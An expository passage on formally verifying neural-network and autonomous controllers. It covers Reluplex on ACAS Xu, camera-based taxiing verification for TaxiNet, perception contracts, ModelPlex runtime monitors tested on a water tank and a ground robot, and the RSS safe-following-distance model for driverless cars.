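ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which might not fit in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, together under 3 MB, to replace the table. Each network takes five measured quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers can write a requirement for such a network in one line, for example that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead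 within a stated range of distances.

Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver for such requirements. The networks consist of neurons that each add up weighted inputs, pass on the total if it is positive, and output 0 otherwise. The paper's example has one input x, two neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose we ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0 and repairs one violation at a time. It first sets y to 0.5, because 0 is too small. Then y no longer equals a + b, so the solver raises a to 0.5. That requires x to be 0.5, which makes −x negative and leaves b at 0. Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer. In a real check, the solver searches for an input that violates the requirement, so any answer is a counterexample.

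To prove that no counterexample exists, the solver may have to consider a neuron's two cases separately. For example, suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or more, then a = x, b = 0 and y = x. If x is negative, then a = 0, b = −x and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Guy Katz and his co-authors often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

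Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a set of situations with the intruder directly ahead. Checking a requirement about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the requirement was at fault and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

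These checks are now a standard exercise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, some of which originally took days. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The tool that came second was written with Claude Code in two months.

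The winning tool still left 2,994 of 60,000 checks on one family of image classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The tools can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which does not guarantee a correct verdict. The competition includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools.

### No formula for a runway

The smallest version of TaxiNet takes a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁰⁸, and nearly all of them look like random static. A proof has to cover the images that a camera could take from each position. It cannot cover every possible image, because no controller can steer by images unrelated to the aircraft's position. But no formula picks out the images a camera could take, and skid marks, puddles and shadows change the pixels in more ways than anyone can list.

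Many verification problems avoid this difficulty by starting from one real image and allowing each pixel to change slightly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition allows a change of 1/255 of the full range, which is a single shade. The resulting set of images is easy to define and covers faint noise. A shadow across the centre line changes some pixels by far more, so an image with such a shadow falls outside the set, although a pilot would still recognise the runway.

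Researchers have tried three ways to work around the missing formula: imitating the camera, measuring how often the network is wrong, and limiting how wrong it may be. We can compare them using a hypothetical case in which a white fire hose lies on the runway, a few metres from the centre line, and no image in anyone's data shows such a thing.

### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with another neural network. (Sydney Katz and Guy Katz are different researchers.) This network, a generator, takes the aircraft's position and heading and produces an image of the runway as seen from there. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator improves until the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Two extra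 inputs account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

If the generator's output goes straight into the small version of TaxiNet, the two form a single network with four inputs. Engineers can set a range for each input, as they can for ACAS Xu.

The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, showing a 200 m stretch of one runway from the wing of a Cessna. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how the researchers simplified the problem to make it manageable. They shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to the 8 by 16 grey ones, and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

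The runway's edges are 10 m from the centre line. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the range of steering angles that the combined network could produce, and then which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error will stay on it. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it will reach a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remain there.

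The theorem covers every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match the camera's. Sydney Katz and colleagues tested this by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. The test showed that another generator they had trained produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator could have been valid without covering any view of a dash.

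But a comparison with the training images cannot show what is missing from them. No setting of the four inputs produces an image of a runway with a fire hose on it, so the theorem does not cover that case.

Another weakness is that the two extra inputs have no clear physical meaning, so nobody can tell from their ranges what conditions a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities such as lighting instead, so lighting becomes a known unknown with a stated range. Its generated runway images score 0.904 for structural similarity to simulator images kept out of training, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarly sized generator used in the 2021 proof scores 0.849.

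They tested their verification procedure on a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using a generator from the 2024 paper. The problem has 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. The 2024 method had left 3,868 undecided. The new procedure left none undecided after 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. It found that 6,536 cells were safe and 3,464 contained a run that failed. Most of the failures were due to the car's limited braking rather than its camera. The car's maximum deceleration is about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In roughly 32 per cent of the starting conditions, it could not stop in time even with perfect vision.

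These results show that computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the link to the real camera remains unproved, and their training images also came from a simulator.

### Error rates from 11,108 images

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did without a model of images altogether. They studied Boeing's full TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They ran it on 11,108 test images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it gave each answer. For this purpose they sorted positions into five groups and headings into three. The results for heading were:

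| Actual heading | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network does much better when the aircraft is heading left, perhaps because of where the camera sits. The researchers used these percentages in place of the camera and network in a simple model of the aircraft and its controller. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction.

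Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. If TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is heading left, the controller usually steers right. When errors in the position estimate are included, the published percentages give a 27 per cent chance of a needless right turn at the first step. After that turn, the aircraft is right of the centre line and heading right, and the chance that the controller steers right again is about 4 per cent. The model counts this second turn as turning too far, so the chance of turning too far within two steps is about 1 per cent. The model is crude, since a real aircraft could turn right twice without exceeding 35 degrees, but developers can use it to see which errors matter most.

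The size of this model depends on the number of position and heading groups, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for a solver. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a 30-step run. Because the percentages are estimates, the team also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but within two hours they could do this only for runs of up to four steps.

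Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are, and will remain, a fair sample of what the camera sees in use. The hose breaks that assumption. TaxiNet might mistake it for the centre line in every image, while the model still gives the network a 67.5 per cent chance of recognising a straight heading. The model also generates the error at each step independently of earlier ones. On a real taxiway, a hose or a long shadow could cause the same error for several seconds and push the aircraft steadily to one side, which is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors.

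*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a related statistical method, conformal prediction, to a simulated taxiing aircraft with 15 combinations of position and heading. Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a set of candidates that includes the true one with a chosen probability. This lets the system account for its uncertainty, but the probability is again guaranteed only if new images come from the same source as the old ones.

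### A bound on the error

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his group put a bound on how wrong a vehicle's vision system may be, then prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within it. Mitra calls the errors within this bound the "known unknowns". Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the approach to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

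The group's term for such a bound is a perception contract. For each true state x of the vehicle, the contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment within stated limits, the vision system's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimates from M(x), the vehicle meets its safety requirement.

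This is assume-guarantee reasoning, with the vision system as one part and the controller as the other. Suppose the vision system always estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line to within 2 m, and the controller turns the aircraft back whenever the estimate reaches 5 m. At a true distance of 7 m, the estimate is at least 5 m, so the aircraft always starts to turn back by that point. If the runway's edge is 10 m from the centre line, control engineers only have to prove that 3 m is enough room for the turn, which they can do without analysing any images.

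Establishing conformance is the hard part. Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. It has to stay within a series of ever smaller boxes or break off the landing. The study used real vision software and varied two environmental conditions, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

They could not prove conformance, so they measured it. To know the true rate to within 1 percentage point, with 99.9 per cent confidence, they needed this many samples:

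n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The researchers took 40,000 samples, fitted a bound to them, and calculated everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates stayed within the bound. Where the aircraft could leave the boxes, their program divided the starting positions more finely, removed lighting conditions that caused large errors, and tried again. After 12 rounds, it had a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove correctness.

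The search also unexpectedly found that vision failed in normal light when the sun stood at certain angles, because glare hid the runway markings. It worked at the same angles in dimmer light. An engineer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would have missed this combined effect.

The final bound contained 92.4 per cent of the estimates, but the safety theorem requires it to contain all of them. The researchers therefore ran 30 simulated landings in the approved conditions, and all of them stayed within the boxes. About 1.4 per cent of the estimates on these landings, or roughly 14 per landing, fell outside the bound, apparently without doing harm. Thirty landings is a small sample, because even if one landing in 20 failed, there would be a 21 per cent chance of 30 successes in a row. In the lighting conditions the program had removed, eight of ten landings failed, so those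 conditions were dangerous and not only hard to analyse.

Perception contracts handle the fire hose better than the other two methods because correctness depends on the size of the error, whatever the image looks like. If the hose shifts the estimate by 1 m and the bound is 2 m, the proof still applies even though nobody anticipated a hose, just as the depot robot's braking range covered spilled rice. If the shift is 4 m, conformance fails and the guarantee no longer holds. You can't predict this from the measured rate, which applies only to images from the same source as the samples.

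### Recognising an unfamiliar image

All three methods would benefit from a program that recognises images unlike the data. Such a detector usually scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images and the controller uses one image a second, ten minutes of taxiing will produce about six false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unusual images through.

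Developers have plenty of ordinary images for measuring false alarms, but they can measure missed detections only on strange images that somebody has chosen for the test. A detector that catches all the snow and fog in a test set may still miss a hose, so its test score doesn't measure how often it would catch unknown unknowns.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a related safeguard on TaxiNet. They looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied large errors on a separate set of 5,554 images, then rejected any new image that showed one of those patterns. The safeguard accepted 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 test images, and the share of correct headings rose from 70 to 76 per cent. The gain is modest, and it comes from recognising errors like those already in the data, so the safeguard would still accept an image of a hose that produced a different pattern.

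When the safeguard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops or switches to a safe mode after ten rejections in a row. The model treats these rejections as independent, which makes the probability of ten in a row about 3 in 100 million. In fog, after one rejection another would probably follow, so the system could stop far more often than the model predicts, which would be inconvenient but appropriate in those conditions.

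In 2023, Li and colleagues listed detecting changed conditions as future work. Mitra has since co-written *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025). It criticizes the usual reliance on bounded errors and known distributions as "rigid assumptions". The team instead represents each error probability as a range and adjusts the overall guarantee to the conditions in which the system is tested. So far they have tried this on an artificial vision model and a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill, both much simpler than a runway. The adjustment also requires data from the new conditions, which an aircraft doesn't have when it first encounters a fire hose.

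### Can anyone check the bound?

Defenders of perception contracts can reply that an explicit bound can be tested, even if it is imperfect. A program can't reliably check whether an image shows a runway, but "the estimate is within 2 m of the truth" is a claim about two numbers, which a regulator can test with new images from another airport. If the bound fails there, the regulator knows which part of the argument has failed. Engineers can then improve the network without repeating the proof about the controller, as long as the bound stays the same.

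Checking the bound while the vehicle is moving is harder, because its true position is unknown. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the contract in reverse. For each estimate, the program computes which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of them. If the camera estimates a 20 m gap to the car in front, and the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23 m, the vehicle brakes as it would for 14 m.

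Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on a car that uses its camera to keep its lane and follow the vehicle ahead. In 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, the correction prevented the failure in 33, or 73 per cent, and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They suggest that it may have failed in the other 12 because the sets of possible states, which the program had learned from data, did not always include the true one. Experts also have to choose which features of the environment, such as rain or fog, to vary in the data.

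Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who has worked with Mitra on landing systems, told Nautilus that most errors come from things people think they know but don't. A bound that is too narrow is an error of this kind, and the correction program cannot detect it from the camera alone. A second sensor, such as a satellite receiver, can help reveal it. If the camera's position is supposed to be within 2 m of the truth and the receiver's within 1 m, the two should never differ by more than 3 m. If they differ by 4 m, at least one of the bounds is wrong, and a runtime monitor can raise an alarm even if no program has recognised the hose. But if both sensors are wrong in the same direction, they may still differ by less than 3 m, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

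## A ground robot that checks its proof's assumptions as it moves

Someone has to think of comparing a camera with a satellite receiver and work out the 3 m limit by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from the proof itself. The method produces a formula that is true only if the latest sensor readings fit the model. The machine evaluates the formula in every control cycle and switches to a fallback when it is false. One test case is a wheeled robot that has to avoid moving obstacles.

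### Collisions that count against the robot

No controller can prevent every collision, because somebody can walk into a stationary robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a property called passive safety, which means the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. Obstacles may move in any direction and turn at any time, but the proof assumes that none moves faster than a stated speed V.

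The robot may speed up or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than:

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1) × (A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the braking distance, as for the depot robot. The second is how far the obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the time until the next decision, during which the robot may still be accelerating. If the obstacle is too close, the robot brakes along its current curve.

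Suppose v, b, A and V are all 1 (in metres and seconds) and the robot decides every 0.05 s. The three parts are then 0.5, 1 and 0.2 m, so the obstacle must be more than 1.7 m away. The paper's table gives 0.61 m, which is the distance for a stationary obstacle and looks like a copying error. The theorem uses symbols instead of numbers, so it holds for any values an engineer chooses. The researchers proved it in differential dynamic logic, which was also used for the ACAS X proofs.

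A higher V makes the assumption more likely to hold but slows the robot down. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles never move, but only at 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m to spare, its limit falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. Engineers therefore have a reason to choose a low V, even though obstacles are more likely to exceed it.

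Passive safety also lets the robot stop where an approaching vehicle has no room left to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues proved a stricter version that keeps extra distance for the other party to react and brake. For a person walking at 1 m/s who needs 0.5 s to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², the extra distance is 0.75 m. This version requires two more assumptions, about people's reactions and their braking.

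A robot that never moves is passively safe, so the researchers also proved that theirs can make progress. For example, it can cross an intersection while an obstacle is crossing too. This proof assumes the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because an obstacle that stopped in the intersection could block the robot forever.

### From a proof to a formula

The obvious thing to monitor is the safety requirement itself, but that alarm comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer explain this with a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f into or out of the tank. A monitor that checks whether x is at most m raises its alarm when the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex looks for an earlier sign of trouble, in four steps:

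1. Engineers prove that every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and m.
2. They ask whether the model has at least one run that leads from the previous measurement to the current one.
3. A theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic. It solves the differential equation for the water level, drops every condition that always holds, and keeps the rest as the monitor.
4. In each cycle, the machine puts its measurements into the formula and switches to the fallback if the result is false.

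For the tank, with a plus sign marking the newer values and t for the time since the last decision, the formula is:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0

The conditions are that the controller chose a permitted flow, the level changed by exactly the flow multiplied by the time, the controller ran on schedule, and the level was never negative. A leak makes the second condition false, even if the engineers never thought of leaks.

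Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the tank starts in a safe state and the formula has been true for every pair of successive measurements, the tank is safe now. This result applies to the actual tank, provided the measurements are correct, whereas the ACAS X theorem applies to a model of two aircraft.

Readings from a real sensor would not satisfy the exact equation for long, so a monitor based on it would constantly raise false alarms. The researchers add ranges to the model for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow. The monitor then checks whether any values within those ranges could explain the measurements, and raises an alarm if none could. The ranges cover the known unknowns, so an alarm indicates something outside them.

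The theorem covers the tank up to the latest measurement, but not the next few seconds. ModelPlex has two further monitors for those seconds. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. A prediction monitor checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next cycle if the physics departs from the model by up to a stated amount. That limit is a new assumption, and it is necessary because no controller can guarantee safety if the physics can depart from the model without limit between measurements.

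### One cycle with a fast walker

The robot's monitor checks that the obstacle's measured speed is at most V and that the controller runs on time. It also checks that the robot is braking fully, standing still, or accelerating with enough distance to the obstacle.

Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s with V set to 1 m/s, and a person is walking towards it. In the 0.05 s since the last cycle, the person should have moved at most 5 cm, but the sensors show 7.5 cm, a speed of 1.5 m/s. The condition "1.5 ≤ 1" is false, so the whole formula is false, and the robot overrides its planner and brakes. If the person is 2.4 m away when braking starts, the robot travels 0.5 m in the 1 s it takes to stop, and the person walks 1.5 m, which leaves 0.4 m between them.

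Now suppose the person speeds up when only 1.8 m away. Under the original assumption, the robot could keep accelerating at that distance because the limit was 1.7 m. The monitor raises the alarm just as promptly, but the two now need 2 m between them. They collide after 0.87 s, while the robot is still moving at 0.13 m/s. Passive safety was supposed to rule out even a gentle collision like this. If the engineers had set V to 1.5 m/s, the robot would have kept a distance of 2.25 m.

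Measurement errors make the check less precise. If each position can be wrong by 1 cm, a speed calculated from two positions 0.05 s apart can be wrong by 0.4 m/s. A reading of 1.5 m/s then proves that the person is too fast, but a reading of 1.3 m/s could come from someone walking at 0.9 m/s. To avoid all false alarms, an engineer has to accept readings up to 1.4 m/s, so the check will miss some people who are too fast. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to machines that observe their state only partly, in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018).

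### Tests on a simulated tank and a small robot

The 2016 study tested whether a prover can generate these formulas automatically. The robot's safety proof had 3,350 steps. The prover KeYmaera X derived a controller monitor from the robot's model without human help. The monitor's formula contains 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations, which a processor can evaluate in a tiny fraction of a control cycle. Monitors for the full physics were harder to generate. KeYmaera X produced one only for the water tank, and an older prover, with a lot of manual work, produced one with 19,850 operations for a car's speed control.

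Mitsch and Platzer then simulated the tank with a controller that ran every 2 s and contained a deliberate error. At 4 s, the controller commanded an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced that command with one to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 s, they added a small extra inflow that the model did not include. The controller monitor did not detect it because every command was still acceptable. The full model monitor detected it at 14 s, early enough for draining to work.

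Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, applied the method to a real ground robot. VeriPhy turns a proved model into machine code and proves each translation step correct, so neither a programmer nor a compiler can introduce an error in translation. If rounding in the computer's arithmetic leaves it unclear whether the formula is true, the program treats it as false. Engineers still have to trust the drivers for the sensors and motors.

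The robot was a GoPiGo3, a small kit with two motors, a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it. With a correct controller, it stopped about 3 cm short and the monitor never intervened. A second controller commanded a jump to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected that command about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. When the researchers moved the obstacle towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

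In simulation, the team also tested disturbances of different sizes and obstacles that drove at the robot. The monitor tolerated small disturbances and detected the large ones and the hostile obstacles. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the robot safe in these cases, but the results caption refers to collisions caused by the environment. Perhaps an obstacle hit the robot after it had stopped.

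Bohrer and colleagues state that the fallback is provably safe if the controller is faulty but the surroundings fit the model. If the surroundings don't fit the model, the fallback is only a best effort, without a proof of safety.

The proved part may matter more often than it seems. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues that the biggest external challenge for verification is the "reality gap" between a model of the surroundings and the real world. But he also cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test also appeared in a crude simulation, so they did not depend on details of the world that the simulation had left out. A controller monitor could catch such bugs if they lead to unsafe commands. The study is thin evidence, though, because it covers only one robot.

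### The older Simplex design

Engineers were protecting machines from untrustworthy controllers well before ModelPlex. In the Simplex design, from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, reliable one takes over if the complex one misses a deadline or violates its specification. The complex controller can then be experimental or too complicated to verify. The HACMS geofence worked much the same way.

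Simplex needs a proof that the simple controller is safe, and also that the switch happens while the simple controller can still recover. A robot that hands over 10 cm from a wall gains nothing from having perfectly verified brakes. The designs compare as follows:

| | Simplex | ModelPlex |
|---|---|---|
| **Normally in control** | A complex, unverified controller | Any unverified controller |
| **Reasons to switch** | A missed deadline or a command that breaks the specification | The same, and any measured change that the model cannot produce |
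| **What engineers must verify** | The simple controller and the switching rule | The model, the monitor formula and the fallback |
| **Fit between model and world** | Assumed | Checked in each cycle, as far as the sensors allow |

Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that ModelPlex monitors are used like those in Simplex, but are proved correct and derived from the verified model. Deriving them this way makes it harder to forget a condition. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an engineer who writes the water tank's monitor by hand from the model and checks the water level only at the end of a cycle, even though the condition must also hold at the beginning.

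Engineers can also write the condition themselves and have a tool turn it into a monitor. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites two such tools: Copilot, for systems with strict time limits, and R2U2, which can look for security threats to unmanned aircraft. These tools can check a requirement that nobody has proved anything about, which is useful for software too complicated to model. ModelPlex needs a proof first, and its monitor checks whether that proof applies to the current run.

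### An alarm without a diagnosis

A ModelPlex monitor would raise an alarm when the crate lands in front of the depot robot, unlike a monitor that checks only the robot's operating conditions. The nearest obstacle might be 60 m away in one cycle and 8 m away in the next, although the robot has moved at most 5 m. No run of the model contains such a jump, so the monitor's formula is false. The monitor can detect the jump without representing crates or conveyors, and in this sense it can detect an unknown unknown.

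The monitor doesn't prevent the collision. The robot has only 3 m left when its brakes engage, so it hits the crate at about 8.4 m/s. If the crate had landed 20 m ahead, the robot would have stopped in time, but it would have done so even without the monitor by following its ordinary 15 m rule. The monitor is more useful against problems that build up over several cycles, such as brakes that gradually weaken or a slow leak into a tank.

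Bohrer and colleagues' monitor wouldn't raise an alarm for a harmless crate. To avoid false alarms, it checks only that the remaining distance is enough for the robot to drive at its current speed until the next decision, not that the distance matches the model's prediction. A crate that lands 30 cm in front of the GoPiGo3 leaves enough room, and the robot then stops for it as for any other obstacle. The looser check avoids alarms for surprises that don't threaten safety, but it also means engineers aren't alerted to those events, which their model doesn't account for.

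An event that changes no measured variable causes no alarm. The GoPiGo3's sensor has a 25-degree field of view, so at 30 cm it covers a strip only 13 cm wide, and it detects only about 94 per cent of obstacles within that strip. A cat approaching from the side doesn't affect the formula until it walks in front of the sensor. Mitsch and colleagues dealt with blind spots by weakening the requirement. In one of their theorems, a collision with an obstacle the robot could not see does not violate the weaker requirement, provided the robot stayed within the area it could observe.

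The same applies to quantities the model leaves out. Mitsch and Platzer proved that their theorem about the tank holds however such quantities change, giving the water's temperature as an example. Without this, every warm day would cause an alarm. But if hot water could crack the tank, the monitor would give no warning until the level began to fall.

Leahy and colleagues call for ways to detect that a model no longer reflects the machine or its surroundings, and write that runtime monitors aren't designed for this. That seems too strong, since ModelPlex was designed to do this. Their case is better on diagnosis, because a false formula shows only that one change did not fit the model. The cause might be a broken sensor, a rare event or a model that was wrong from the start. Mitsch and Platzer suggest revising a model that causes frequent alarms, so engineers learn about a bad model only after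 the machine has operated outside it many times.

### Choosing what to do next

Leahy and colleagues showed with their braking example that a monitor cannot choose the fallback. Engineers have to choose it in advance, for a situation that by definition they haven't described, and most choose to have the system stop.

The fallback often depends on the assumption that has just failed. The tank's fallback is to drain, but it can't drain if the alarm comes from an outlet valve that has jammed shut. If the depot robot detects that its brakes are weak, its fallback is to use those brakes. Stopping can also be dangerous even when the brakes work, for instance in front of a forklift truck. On the road, a driverless car's fallback has made an accident worse.

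In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Nathan Fulton and Platzer studied what a machine could do instead. They combined a ModelPlex monitor with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. While the measurements fit the model, the program may try only actions that the proof permits. When they stop fitting, it may try others to get back to a situation that the model describes. The safety proof doesn't cover these actions, so they have no guarantee.

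Their next paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), obtains a guarantee by starting with several models instead of one. The machine discards each model that its measurements contradict and takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models. Suppose the depot robot has one model in which it brakes at 5 m/s² and another, for a wet floor, in which it brakes at 2 m/s². Until it has braked once, it keeps the 30 m distance that a wet floor requires. If it then measures 5 m/s², it can discard the wet-floor model and use the 15 m rule. Miao and colleagues' correction for cameras is similarly cautious.

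This guarantee holds only if at least one of the models is accurate. The choice between models becomes a known unknown. If no model includes falling objects, the crate may contradict all of them at once, and the robot then has only its best-effort fallback.

Leahy and colleagues would like machines to go further and keep track of their own verification. A robot that detected a change could work out which of its guarantees no longer hold and warn its users that it had become less reliable. It might even run new simulations and update its own verification. Somebody would then have to verify the updating program, as they acknowledge, and that program would have its own model of what can change.

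## Driverless cars: a proved safe distance, crashes outside it, and evidence from miles driven

Under passive safety, the wheeled robot is not responsible for collisions that happen while it is standing still. This rule is little help on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous, so the designers of driverless cars need another way to decide which collisions a car must prevent. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed that a car must prevent the collisions it would be to blame for. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

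A car with traffic on all sides can't avoid a crash if another car swerves into it, so RSS requires only that the car never causes a crash and that it compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS expresses five rules as formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

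### The following distance

The first rule needs a definition of a safe gap. A gap is safe if the cars don't touch even in the worst case, when the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes as gently as the model allows.

Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, in which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It covers 10.4 m in that time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. In symbols:

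d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the rear car's weakest braking, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

The calculation compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once it is slower than the rear car, it stays slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

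The rest of the proof is an induction over time. While the gap is safe, RSS doesn't restrict how the rear car drives. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has 0.5 s to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it doesn't hit the front car during this time, and the argument then repeats from the new safe gap. With several cars nearby, the software can work out the limit for each one separately and apply the strictest. This would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, because that could contradict the requirement to brake for the car ahead.

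*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked this part of RSS by computer. It describes the model in KeYmaera X, the prover from the ACAS X work, and proves that cars following one another in this way do not collide. It also translates the model into Python code so that engineers can compare it with a driving simulator.

Under the theorem, a car obeying the rule never runs into the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than 8 m/s² or reverse. Two further assumptions are that the rear car's brakes can deliver 4 m/s² and that its sensors measure the gap correctly. If every driver obeyed all five rules and stayed within the bounds, there would be no crashes.

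If the front car hits an overturned lorry and stops almost on the spot, the calculation can no longer subtract 25 m for its braking, and the safe gap becomes about 68 m. A car following at 43 m that does only what the rule demands hits the wreck at about 14 m/s. A real car might well avoid it, because a car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 35 m. The pessimistic figure for the following car's brakes leaves a margin that can cover an event outside the assumptions, but there is no such margin if the brakes really do manage only 4 m/s².

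A company could require the 68 m gap, but longer gaps reduce how many cars a lane can carry. At this speed, a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,500 an hour at the shorter gap and fewer than 1,000 at the longer one. Other drivers would also keep moving into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a higher value of B makes the model right more often, but they reject assuming that any car ahead might stop dead, because traffic could not then flow normally.

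### Who decides what is reasonable

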